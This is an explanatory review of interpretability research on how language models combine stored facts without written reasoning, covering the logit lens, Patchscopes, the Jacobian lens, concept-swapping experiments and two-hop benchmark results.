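# Whether Interpretability Methods Can Show How AI Models Combine Stored Knowledge into New Outputs

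## What it means to combine stored knowledge, and what an explanation would have to show

A language model is a program that continues text. Training on an enormous quantity of writing gives it facts, styles and procedures that it can apply to new requests. If asked for a limerick about a noble gas, it will usually write one that appears nowhere in its training text. Image generators do the same with pictures. Interpretability research tries to work out what such models have learned and why they behave as they do, largely by examining the computation inside them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. New outputs are a good example of this gap, because reading the limerick doesn't reveal which pieces of learned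 knowledge the model used or how it combined them.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each word position it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector. A stack of layers then works on these vectors in order. The running vector at one position is the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in, so that after layer $\ell$ the vector is a plain sum:

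$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the bare token, and the other two terms are what the attention and feedforward parts of layer $k$ added. (The formula leaves out some rescaling.) After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token. Because the vector is a sum, researchers can attribute each change in it to the component that made it.

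Attention moves information between word positions. It compares a vector computed at one position with vectors from earlier positions, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and brings over the weighted average of those positions' contents.

The feedforward block works on each position separately. Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that it acts as a memory with keys and values, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives the idea in one line:

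$$y = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, which is a learned pattern, and a value $v_i$, which the neuron adds to the residual stream. The function $\sigma$ converts the match between the incoming vector $x$ and the key into the strength with which the neuron adds $v_i$. If $x$ carries "Tesla" along with "age at death", neurons with suitable keys could add a direction that stands for 86. This is a simplification, because feedforward blocks do more than recall facts, and Barez and colleagues stress that a transformer can hold the same information redundantly in many places.

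The keys and values are part of the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. Stored knowledge is the information in these weights. Information in the prompt, by contrast, arrives as text and exists inside the model only as vectors computed for that text. If a prompt mentions that Tesla died at 86, the model no longer has to recall it. If the prompt also included a table of ages and a table of elements, the model could answer just by matching one string against another. The same applies to anything the model has already written in its answer, since those words become input for the next word. The clearest cases for studying how a model combines stored knowledge are therefore those where it has to answer at once, without writing intermediate steps.

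### One question, three routes to the answer

Answering the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" requires two stored facts: Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. This makes it a two-hop question. The number 86, which connects the two facts but is never stated in the question, is the intermediate concept.

A model that replies "radon" may simply have memorised the answer. If the question and answer appeared together in the training text, perhaps on a quiz page, the model can reproduce the answer without using Tesla's age or the periodic table. Memorisation is also a practical concern when testing models. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that a single copy of a test in the training data can be enough to inflate scores on it.

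The model may instead have taken a shortcut, a learned link that runs directly from part of the question to the answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a model completing a sentence about where the Summer Olympics took place in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The sentence breaks off after "the country of", and the right answer is the United States. A model can answer correctly without using the year 1984, because Johansson's name and "United States" often occur together in its training text. It can also do so because "United States" is a very common continuation of "the country of", whoever the question is about. Sometimes part of a name is enough to guess the country, as with "University of Washington". Yang and colleagues found that 85% of the questions in an earlier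 test set were open to shortcuts. The radon question would be too if enough web pages mentioned both Tesla and radon.

The remaining possibility is that the model retrieved 86 and then used it. Because the layers run in order, the first lookup has to finish early enough to leave layers for the second. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) offers a hypothesis about another, less obvious difficulty. A model learns to output the number when it learns a fact such as Tesla's age at death, but it reads the number as input when it learns which element has number 86. The internal form that suits output may not suit input, in which case the model fails to combine the two facts even though it has both. Models do answer some questions of this kind correctly, at rates that vary widely with the type of fact.

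All three routes produce the same word, so the answer alone doesn't show which one a model used. Suppose developers edited the model's weights to change only one fact, making Tesla's age at death 79. A model that uses the age to find the element should then answer "gold", which is element 79, while one that relies on a memorised answer or a shortcut would still answer "radon". A real model could also have both a weak shortcut and a genuine two-step route that favour the same answer.

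### Degrees of newness

Radon is a modest sort of novelty. The combined statement may be absent from the training text, but the two facts fix it completely.

Some outputs are less novel than this, and others are much more novel. A model that prints the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* has only copied a passage. A limerick about radon is a new arrangement of known parts. Its metre, rhymes and chemistry are all familiar, but thousands of other poems could have been made from them. A new concept or method is the most novel kind of output, because it goes beyond rearranging what was already available. A standard human example is the chemist Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring of carbon atoms.

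Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, drew the best-known distinctions in this area. *Creativity in a Nutshell* (Boden, 2004) defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are new, surprising and valuable, and describes three ways this happens, including combinational and exploratory creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as when Macbeth describes sleep as knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The combination has to have a point, which here is that sleep repairs a worried mind roughly as knitting repairs a sleeve. Exploratory creativity stays inside an accepted style of thinking, such as the sonnet or a branch of chemistry, and finds things in it that nobody had noticed. Boden compares it to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map.

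Transformational creativity changes the rules that determine which ideas are possible. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) gives the example of Kekulé. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out rings, and dropping that constraint opened up aromatic chemistry. The boundary between transformation and exploration is not sharp. Even a trivial rule change permits something the old rules did not, so someone has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental. Boden also reports Wiggins's objection that transformation is only exploration at a higher level, among possible sets of rules. She replies that transformation alters some of the initial rules, whereas exploration leaves them all unchanged.

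*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) argues that Boden's scheme centred on a human creator and is hard to apply to AI, since a machine's output might be real conceptual change or only very sophisticated recombination at scale. In 2009 Boden thought combination the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for computers, because no program had a human adult's store of world knowledge from which to pick combinations worth having. That judgement is now out of date, because training on internet-scale text has removed most of the obstacle. But her distinctions depend on how an idea arose, relative to the rules and ideas its creator already had. They are therefore hard to apply to an output alone, and interpretability could contribute evidence about how the model produced it.

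Boden also usefully distinguishes ideas that are new in history from ideas that are new only to the person who has them. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who compares sleep to knitting without having read *Macbeth*. The girl deserves credit for imagination even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. For a model, the nearest equivalent of not having read the play is not having the idea in its training data. A large language model that makes the same comparison was almost certainly trained on *Macbeth*, probably many times over.

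### What an explanation would have to contain

To explain how a model produced a new output from stored knowledge, a researcher has to show which stored items the model used, what operation joined them, and where in training the items came from.

For the radon question, a full answer would be short. The items are Tesla's age at death and the element with number 86. The operation is substitution, in which the result of one lookup becomes the input to the next. The sources would be something like biographies of Tesla and copies of the periodic table. The limerick is much harder to explain because it draws on rhyme, metre, chemistry and a sense of what is funny, and there is no agreed list of the items or simple name for the operation. Barez and colleagues add that a model may, in all of these cases, work with concepts that have no natural description in human language, which would make part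 of the list of items untranslatable.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Most techniques that trace behaviour back to training examples do not examine the model's internal computation, so they cannot explain how it combines stored knowledge. Finding where in the network a fact has its strongest effect does not show how the model computes with that fact.

### Reading, ablation, patching and steering

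Researchers use four basic procedures to study the inside of a model. Reading means inferring what information a model's internal vectors carry, often by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them. Ablation removes a component or a direction from the computation to see how the output changes. Patching replaces part of the internal activity in one run with activity from another run, or with the representation of another concept; if the output shifts to match, the replaced part influenced it. Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the residual stream, changing its vector $h$ to $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ controls how strongly the addition shifts the output.

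Reading is the easiest of these to do and to over-interpret. A vector can contain information that no later layer uses, including leftovers from earlier processing. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the property of interest.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed that how well a probe can recover information from part of a model doesn't reliably indicate whether the model uses that information there. They studied a small transformer trained to count black shapes on a grid, which processes squares of the picture as a language model processes words. In the final layers, a probe on a square containing a shape could recover the total count with more than 90% accuracy, but the model's answer stayed the same when they patched those squares with activity from a picture with a different count. In the middle layers,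 probes recovered the count only weakly, yet patching in a shape's vector from a two-shape picture could make the model answer "two" for a picture with one shape.

That model was tiny and its task artificial, but a similar mismatch appears in a language model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied an existing truthfulness probe to Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, while the model judged statements true or false under instructions to deceive. They broke the probe down into features, meaning directions in the model's activity that each stand for one recognisable concept. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features, and mostly changed the probe's own output.

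Interventions are stronger evidence, but they can also mislead. If ablating a component changes nothing, the model may still have been using it, because a redundant copy elsewhere can take over. Steering can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use.

Researchers who use patching need to know what they are transplanting. Immanuel Kant died at 79, so a researcher could run the question once about Kant and once about Tesla, move some internal activity from the Kant run into the Tesla run, and see whether the answer changes from "radon" to "gold". If it does, the transplanted activity affected the answer. But a patch in an early layer may have transferred Kant's identity, and one in a late layer may have transferred the finished answer. To show that the model used the number to reach its answer, the researcher would have to replace 86 with 79 inside the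 model and leave everything else unchanged.

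## Detecting the middle step when a model joins two facts

If a model retrieves Tesla's age at death to reach the answer "radon", it should contain some trace of the number 86 before it outputs that answer. The logit lens is the simplest tool for finding this trace.

### The logit lens

A language model normally scores the possible next tokens once, after its last layer. The logit lens applies the same scoring step to the vector from an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer there and then. *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by a writer who goes by nostalgebraist, introduced the method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In symbols:

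$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. LayerNorm rescales it, the matrix $W_U$ turns the result into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The model already contains these parts, so the lens needs no training.

Looking only at the top-scoring token can miss an interesting one in third or tenth place among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Researchers therefore often pick a token in advance, such as "86" for the radon question, and follow its rank from layer to layer. If "86" started thousands of places down, climbed close to the top in the middle layers and then fell as "radon" overtook it, that would suggest a two-step computation. Many papers report the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top token and 0.1 for the tenth. When a name has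 several tokens, researchers usually follow only the first, such as "Stevie" for Stevie Wonder.

The lens works as well as it does because each layer adds to the same running vector, so the middle layers tend to stay in roughly the format the last layer uses. But *interpreting GPT* points out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same outputs, and the lens would then return nonsense. Some real models come close to this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found nothing interpretable with the plain lens before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while a specially trained lens gave sensible predictions from the same layers.

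### Early evidence for the two hops

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used the lens to look for each hop separately. (Yang was also first author of the study of shortcuts with the Olympics example, which came out nine months later.) The team gave three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 model 45,595 unfinished sentences, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is".

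The test for the first hop compared the model's run on the sentence about "Superstition" with its run on the same sentence naming another song. If the model identifies the singer, "Stevie" should score higher when the sentence mentions "Superstition". At the best layer, this happened 71% of the time in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

Yang and colleagues tested the second hop with a kind of steering. They nudged the model's internal vector in the direction that most increases the score for "Stevie", then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions did move closer in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, so a bigger model was no better at this step. Both tests succeeded together about 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. This joint rate varied widely by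 type of question, reaching 82% in the middle-sized model for the national anthem of a country identified by its president. Even a rate that high shows only that a two-step pathway exists, since the model may reach its actual answer mainly by some other pathway.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examines when each hop happens. It uses Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector from one run of the model into a second prompt, where the model describes what the vector represents. The second prompt contains lines like "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and ends with a placeholder for the copied vector. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which has 40 layers, the intermediate concept first became readable at about layer 8 on average. The final answer became readable at about layer 17, at the last word of the question.

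The intermediate concept often appeared later when a model failed. In LLaMA 3 8B, it appeared at about layer 12 when the model could answer questions about each fact separately but got the combined question wrong, compared with layer 9 when it succeeded. By then the model may already have passed the layers that hold the second fact. Biran and colleagues tested this by "back-patching", in which they inserted a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same word position and ran the model from there. This corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

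This count is generous because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a question as rescued if any pair gave the right answer, which they could recognise only because they already knew it. But the inserted vector came from the model's own run on the same question, so the procedure added no outside information. In the rescued cases, the model had the knowledge it needed but too few layers left to use it.

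On longer chains, a model's final answer can become readable before the intermediate concepts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found no such cases on two-hop questions. On four-hop questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, and the first intermediate concept at layer 5.6. They propose that the model recalls many related facts in parallel, at several word positions, and selects among them later. A shortcut from the question to the answer could also produce this order.

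### Right answers with no visible middle step

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied a broader set of 18 tasks, all of the form $y = g(f(x))$. The function $f$ maps the input to an intermediate concept, and $g$ maps that concept to the answer. In one task, $f$ finds a word's opposite and $g$ translates it into Spanish, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then "auténtico". In another, $f$ finds a film's director and $g$ finds the director's year of birth, so *Cape Fear* leads to Martin Scorsese and then 1942. Other tasks involved arithmetic, capital cities and company headquarters. The model had to infer each task from ten solved examples in the prompt, which showed only the inputs and final answers.

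Khandelwal and Pavlick first measured the "compositionality gap", which is how often a model fails the combined question when it can do every step separately. On four representative tasks, the gap was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, and 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. Most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes, and the gap did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Some of the gap may be due to the prompts. When the researchers also described the task in words, as in "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models got larger. Written reasoning also helped. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, while o4-mini, an OpenAI model of the same generation that reasons before answering, had a gap of 18%.

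They then applied the logit lens to questions that Llama 3 3B had answered correctly. On the Spanish task, the English opposite ranked high in the middle layers before the Spanish word replaced it. On the film task, no sign of the director appeared, although the model gave the right year.

Most individual questions showed either a clear intermediate concept or little sign of one. In 82% of them, the best reciprocal rank of any intermediate concept was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The visibility of an intermediate concept was only weakly related to the model's accuracy on a task. Tasks of the same form could also leave different traces, as adding 10 and doubling did compared with adding 100 and doubling.

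A better predictor was the geometry of the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens where they enter and leave the network. Some tasks are close to a translation in this space. The word has its geometrical sense here and means moving every point by the same distance in the same direction. One fixed vector $t$ then takes every input to its answer:

$$u(g(f(x))) \approx e(x) + t$$

In this formula, $e(x)$ is the input vector for $x$, and $u$ gives the output vector for the first token of the answer. If naming capitals were a perfect translation, the step from "France" to "Paris" would be the same as the step from "Japan" to "Tokyo", and a model could make it directly, without an intermediate concept. Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted a translation to 100 examples of each task and tested it on the rest. Tasks that the translation fitted better showed weaker traces of an intermediate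 concept, and the fit accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in trace strength between tasks ($r^2 = 0.65$). Other models gave similar results.

The relationship is suggestive, but only 12 tasks had enough correct answers to include, and a correlation doesn't show that the geometry causes the model to take the direct route. The measure of fit could also favour tasks whose answers are similar tokens, such as birth years, because a single vector might be close to all of them without distinguishing one film from another.

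### Absent or unreadable

The director may be missing from the lens's output because the model learned to go from the film to the year without representing Scorsese, or because it represents him in a form that the lens can't turn into a word. The lens detects him only if "Martin", the first token of his name, becomes likely, and a vector could identify him without making that happen. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to recover such intermediate concepts from early layers, even when they were not among the lens's top tokens.

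As a further check, Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a version of Patchscopes. Intermediate concepts again appeared in the tasks where the lens had shown them, but the link with embedding geometry was weaker ($r^2 = 0.30$).

The other check was a patching experiment that addresses a problem in the Kant and Tesla example, where a late patch might carry over the finished answer. Researchers took internal activity from a run that was finding a different word's opposite in German, at the point where the intermediate concept was most visible, and inserted it into a Spanish run. The score for the new word's opposite in Spanish rose by 0.20. A finished German answer can't explain that rise, which suggests that the model translated the transplanted concept. The patch had a much larger effect on the original answer, whose score fell by 0.95. The score for the German answer also rose,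 by 0.24, so the patch had carried over more than the concept alone.

These patches had smaller effects on questions with no visible intermediate concept. This is some evidence that the model skips the middle step on those questions, but it covers only the positions and layers the researchers patched. Researchers have since run a more direct test by swapping the concept itself, using a refinement called the Jacobian lens.

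Searches that rely on a reading method can also miss what that method cannot read. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) looks for attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, that carry the intermediate concept towards the answer. A suitable head should matter when the model has to infer the concept but not when the prompt supplies it. For heads specific to one language, Patchscopes must also be able to read the concept in the same layer, so a head that carried it in a form Patchscopes cannot read would be excluded.

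A visible intermediate concept isn't conclusive evidence either. Khandelwal and Pavlick saw clear intermediate concepts on many questions that the model answered wrongly.

### Keeping shortcuts out of the questions

Because the inside of a model can be hard to read, much depends on choosing questions that shortcuts are unlikely to solve. Biran and colleagues checked for shortcuts by deleting parts of each question. For example, the answer to "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" is Yoko Ono, and the middle step is John Lennon. They also tried "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the question if the model still answered "Yoko Ono". This removes answers that the model gives because they are popular or because it links the song directly to Ono. It can miss a question that the model has memorised whole, because the shortened versions may not trigger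 the memory. They also tested each fact separately, to distinguish failing to combine the facts from not knowing them.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* used invented facts, which rules out memorised answers. However, models seem to combine such facts less readily than facts from their original training.

A set of questions from January 2026 uses real facts but joins them in ways that hardly anyone would write down. The radon question is typical, and another asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Each type of question has many possible answers, so a model that always guessed the most common one would score below 5%. The set also excludes steps that barely require a lookup, such as identifying "the 17th US president", a phrase so often used for Andrew Johnson that it works almost like his name.

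### How well models combine facts without writing

On these questions the models had to give the answer immediately, with no written reasoning:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (best setting) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Missing facts don't explain this, since Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single steps right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first. The Gemini figures are slightly less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. The test counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came back with it, but some reasoning could have gone unreported.

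"Filler" here means the numbers from 1 to 300, written in the prompt after the question. They contain no useful information, but the model can do extra computation at each number's position and use the results at later positions. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler, while Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% on a set of mathematics problems.

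Newer models do considerably better. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff compared 14 models by how long a task can take a human before the model's success rate without written reasoning falls to 50%. GPT-5.5 reached about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the later GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with much higher scores on tasks that require several steps in sequence, including chains of lookups. This estimate is rough because Astra came close to the maximum score on the tests.

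An informal comparison on 24 newly written prompts illustrates the change. One question starts from Belgrade and asks for the inventor its airport is named after, the number of letters in his surname, and the element with that atomic number. Astra named the element in all 20 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, named it in 30%. When the question described Belgrade only as the capital furthest downstream on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra's score fell to 20% and Sol's to zero.

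Astra's design may be part of the reason. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses "recurrent depth", which sends the internal vectors through some layers more than once, although OpenAI's researchers say they limited its use. A repeated pass could let the model look up facts in its early layers again, much as researchers do by hand with back-patching. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more capable model, not to recurrent depth.

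Astra probably hadn't memorised answers to questions written after its training, but it could still have skipped some steps. For example, it might have linked Belgrade's airport directly to the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The experiments with the logit lens and Patchscopes used much smaller models with public weights. OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of Astra or Gemini 3 Pro, so outside researchers can't look for the intermediate concepts in the models that combine facts best.

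## Reading and swapping concepts the model does not say

Finding "86" inside a model suggests that it recalled Tesla's age, but replacing the 86 with 79 would be a stronger test. To replace one concept without disturbing the rest, researchers need to know which direction in the residual stream represents it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for finding such directions, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and ran most of their experiments on Claude models.

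### How the Jacobian lens works

The logit lens reads a middle layer as if the layers after it did nothing. The Jacobian lens instead replaces those layers with an estimate of their average effect.

Suppose researchers slightly change one number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and word position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position and, through attention, at later positions. For a small enough change, the effect is proportional to its size. A table called a Jacobian matrix records how strongly each number in the final vector responds to each number in the earlier one. The lens is an average of these tables:

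$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\right]$$

The fraction is one such table, for the effect of the vector at position $t$ on the final vector at position $t'$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, here over starting positions $t$, over the same and later positions $t'$, and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text. This gives one matrix per layer. To read a vector, researchers multiply it by the matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

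$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The result is a ranked list of the words that the vector would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. If $J_\ell$ left every vector unchanged, this method would be the same as the logit lens.

The averaging matters because a concept's effect depends on the context. In a question about a spider's legs, activity that stands for "spider" pushes the model towards "8". In a ghost story, it might push the model towards "cobweb". Over many unrelated passages, these context-specific effects tend to average out, leaving the more general effect of making the word "spider" more likely at some point.

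The tuned lens, the specially trained lens mentioned earlier, learns to predict the model's final output from a middle layer, so it can show the answer before the model has computed it. On a question whose middle step was Mars and whose answer was "red", it showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". It is less likely to show the answer too early because it measures what a small change to the vector causes, not which outputs usually accompany that vector.

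*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the two untrained readings on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt was the unfinished sentence "the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" ranked higher.

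In Gurnee and colleagues' tests on two-hop questions, the Jacobian lens was only modestly better than the logit lens at detecting the intermediate concept. Its advantage was larger in finding directions that the model uses, since removing the directions it found changed the output about twice as much as removing those the logit lens found.

The lens can also show several steps in order. Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" without writing anything first. The number 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the network, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. Separate patching experiments showed that the same depths mattered for the calculation.

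### Replacing the spider with an ant

The Jacobian lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Researchers can therefore measure how much of the "spider" direction and how much of the "ant" direction a vector contains, exchange the two amounts, and let the model carry on:

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The two columns of $V$ are the directions for "spider" and "ant". Applying the pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ to $h$ gives the amount of each, $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If $h$ contained 5 units of spider and 1 of ant, it would now contain 1 of spider and 5 of ant. Any part of $h$ at right angles to both directions is unchanged.

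Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" at every word position, the answer became 6. This change would be hard to explain if the model had gone directly from "spins webs" to "8".

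A similar swap worked across languages. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big", and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" before the answer. Replacing these with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The same method can change the rhyme a model has planned for a line of verse.

The researchers then tried 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement concept at random from the same category as the original. They counted a swap as successful if the answer fitting the new concept became the model's top answer. Swaps succeeded in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

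A failed swap doesn't show that the model took a shortcut, because the lens's direction may not match the model's own representation of the concept well. The successful swaps also don't show how often models work in two steps, because Gurnee and colleagues chose questions that depend on an unspoken concept and, before intervening, checked that the lens could detect it.

A swap can also succeed even if the model does not use the intermediate concept to work out its answer. The "spider" direction might contain a little of the direction for "8", and the "ant" direction a little of the direction for "6", in which case the swap would insert the new answer directly. Similarly, when asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might combine a vague "Frenchness" with the request for a capital and reach "Paris" without identifying the country.

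To test whether swapping the intermediate concept worked only because it carried the answer with it, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which is good evidence that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

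### A small part of the activity does most of the work

These results don't show whether another pattern representing the same concept would change the answer just as effectively as the lens's direction. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second representation of each concept without using the lens. For China, they averaged the model's activity over prompts with different clues implying China and different questions about it. They then subtracted the average for all the concepts.

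They split this pattern into two parts. One was the closest match they could build by adding together up to 25 lens directions, and the other was whatever remained. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the pattern's variance. They then used each part to make swaps on 90 two-hop questions:

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to fit the new concept |
|---|---|
| Single-word lens directions, as before | 60% |
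| Lens part of the pattern | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 6% |

In the last test, the researchers held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values throughout the network, so that later layers couldn't write the new concept into them. The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder had worked mostly by changing the lens coordinates in later layers.

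This makes the earlier warning about probes more specific. A probe could identify China from the large remainder, even though the model's answer depended mainly on the small part that the lens picks out.

### Using one concept in many questions

A shared representation that many different lookups can use helps a model combine facts in ways it has not seen before. Gurnee and colleagues tested for one by making the same swap, from France to China, in prompts that asked for different facts. The model's answers changed to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent.

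The full test covered 16 kinds of question, four each about countries, months, animals and number words. Of the 192 swaps, 76 produced the right answer for the new concept. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. *J-Space* describes the result as meaningful evidence that models reuse concepts, but not as perfect control over the answer.

Success rates differed widely between categories. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, as did 34 of the 96 month and animal swaps combined, but none of the 48 number swaps did. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence that the model has a reusable representation of a country, but no evidence that it has one for small numbers.

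Many failed swaps still moved the model toward the intended answer. The model typically kept its original answer, but the new one often appeared further down its list of likely answers. Swaps worked better when the original concept was already strongly present in the lens, and number words were not. The model may calculate with small numbers in another part of its activity, or represent them in directions that don't match the lens's directions for number words.

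The lens does work for numbers in some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage with lines of fixed width and asked how many characters a line contained. They swapped each count in the forties for the matching one in the sixties, which in one case changed the answer from 46 to 65. When the question asked only for the number's first letter, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S", although the model never stated a number. Replacing Tesla's 86 with 79 might therefore work, but a failure would be hard to interpret.

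When the researchers asked the model only to continue the passage, it broke lines at about the right width. No count appeared in the lens, and the swap did not move the line breaks. The model must have kept track of the width in some form that the lens doesn't capture.

A passage in Spanish gave a similar result. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's example of a famous author in the passage's language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

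A model can evidently use the same information through more than one route. The lens seems better suited to revealing knowledge that the model applies to a particular question than the routine skills it uses to write. When a model writes a limerick about radon, for example, the lens might reveal the chemistry it draws on but miss much of how it produces the metre.

### Removing the active concepts

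Swaps test one concept at a time. Gurnee and colleagues also tried removing the most active concepts together. At every word position, they deleted the ten strongest lens directions across a band of layers. They kept the directions for any word already among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to disrupt its intermediate steps without affecting its ability to say the answer.

Sonnet 4.5 normally answers nearly all of the test's two-hop questions correctly. Ablating the widest band of layers reduced its accuracy almost to zero but changed its predictions of ordinary text much less. Where those predictions changed, the model often remained fluent but lost track of something it had inferred, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

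In a wider set of 14 tasks, the ablated model did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice exams, judging sentiment and grammar, picking the odd one out, and finding an answer in a supplied passage. It did much worse at translating, completing analogies, summarizing, writing sonnets, decoding a simple cipher, and answering two-hop questions. On these tasks it scored well below the smaller Haiku 4.5.

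With its active concepts removed, the model also did badly on open trivia questions, many of which require only one fact, so the ablation doesn't cleanly test whether a model combines facts. It may harm any task in which the model has to supply content that the prompt doesn't contain. Multiple-choice exams don't require this, because the model only has to recognise the right answer among the options.

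The model's performance on school arithmetic problems held up much better when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. According to Gurnee and colleagues, this is because writing puts the intermediate results in the text, so the model no longer has to carry them through its middle layers as unspoken concepts.

### What the lens misses

The lens has one direction per token, so it can only identify concepts that fit in a single token. For example, it shows "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that led up to the word and stopped just before it. They recorded the model's average activity at the end of these passages, then found the direction that best distinguished that word from the others.

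With this version they could replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, which changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. Swapping only the first tokens of the two names did not work. On 126 two-hop questions, the ordinary lens got much worse as the name of the intermediate concept grew from one token to four, while the template lens stayed about equally accurate. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes reads out the final answer too early.

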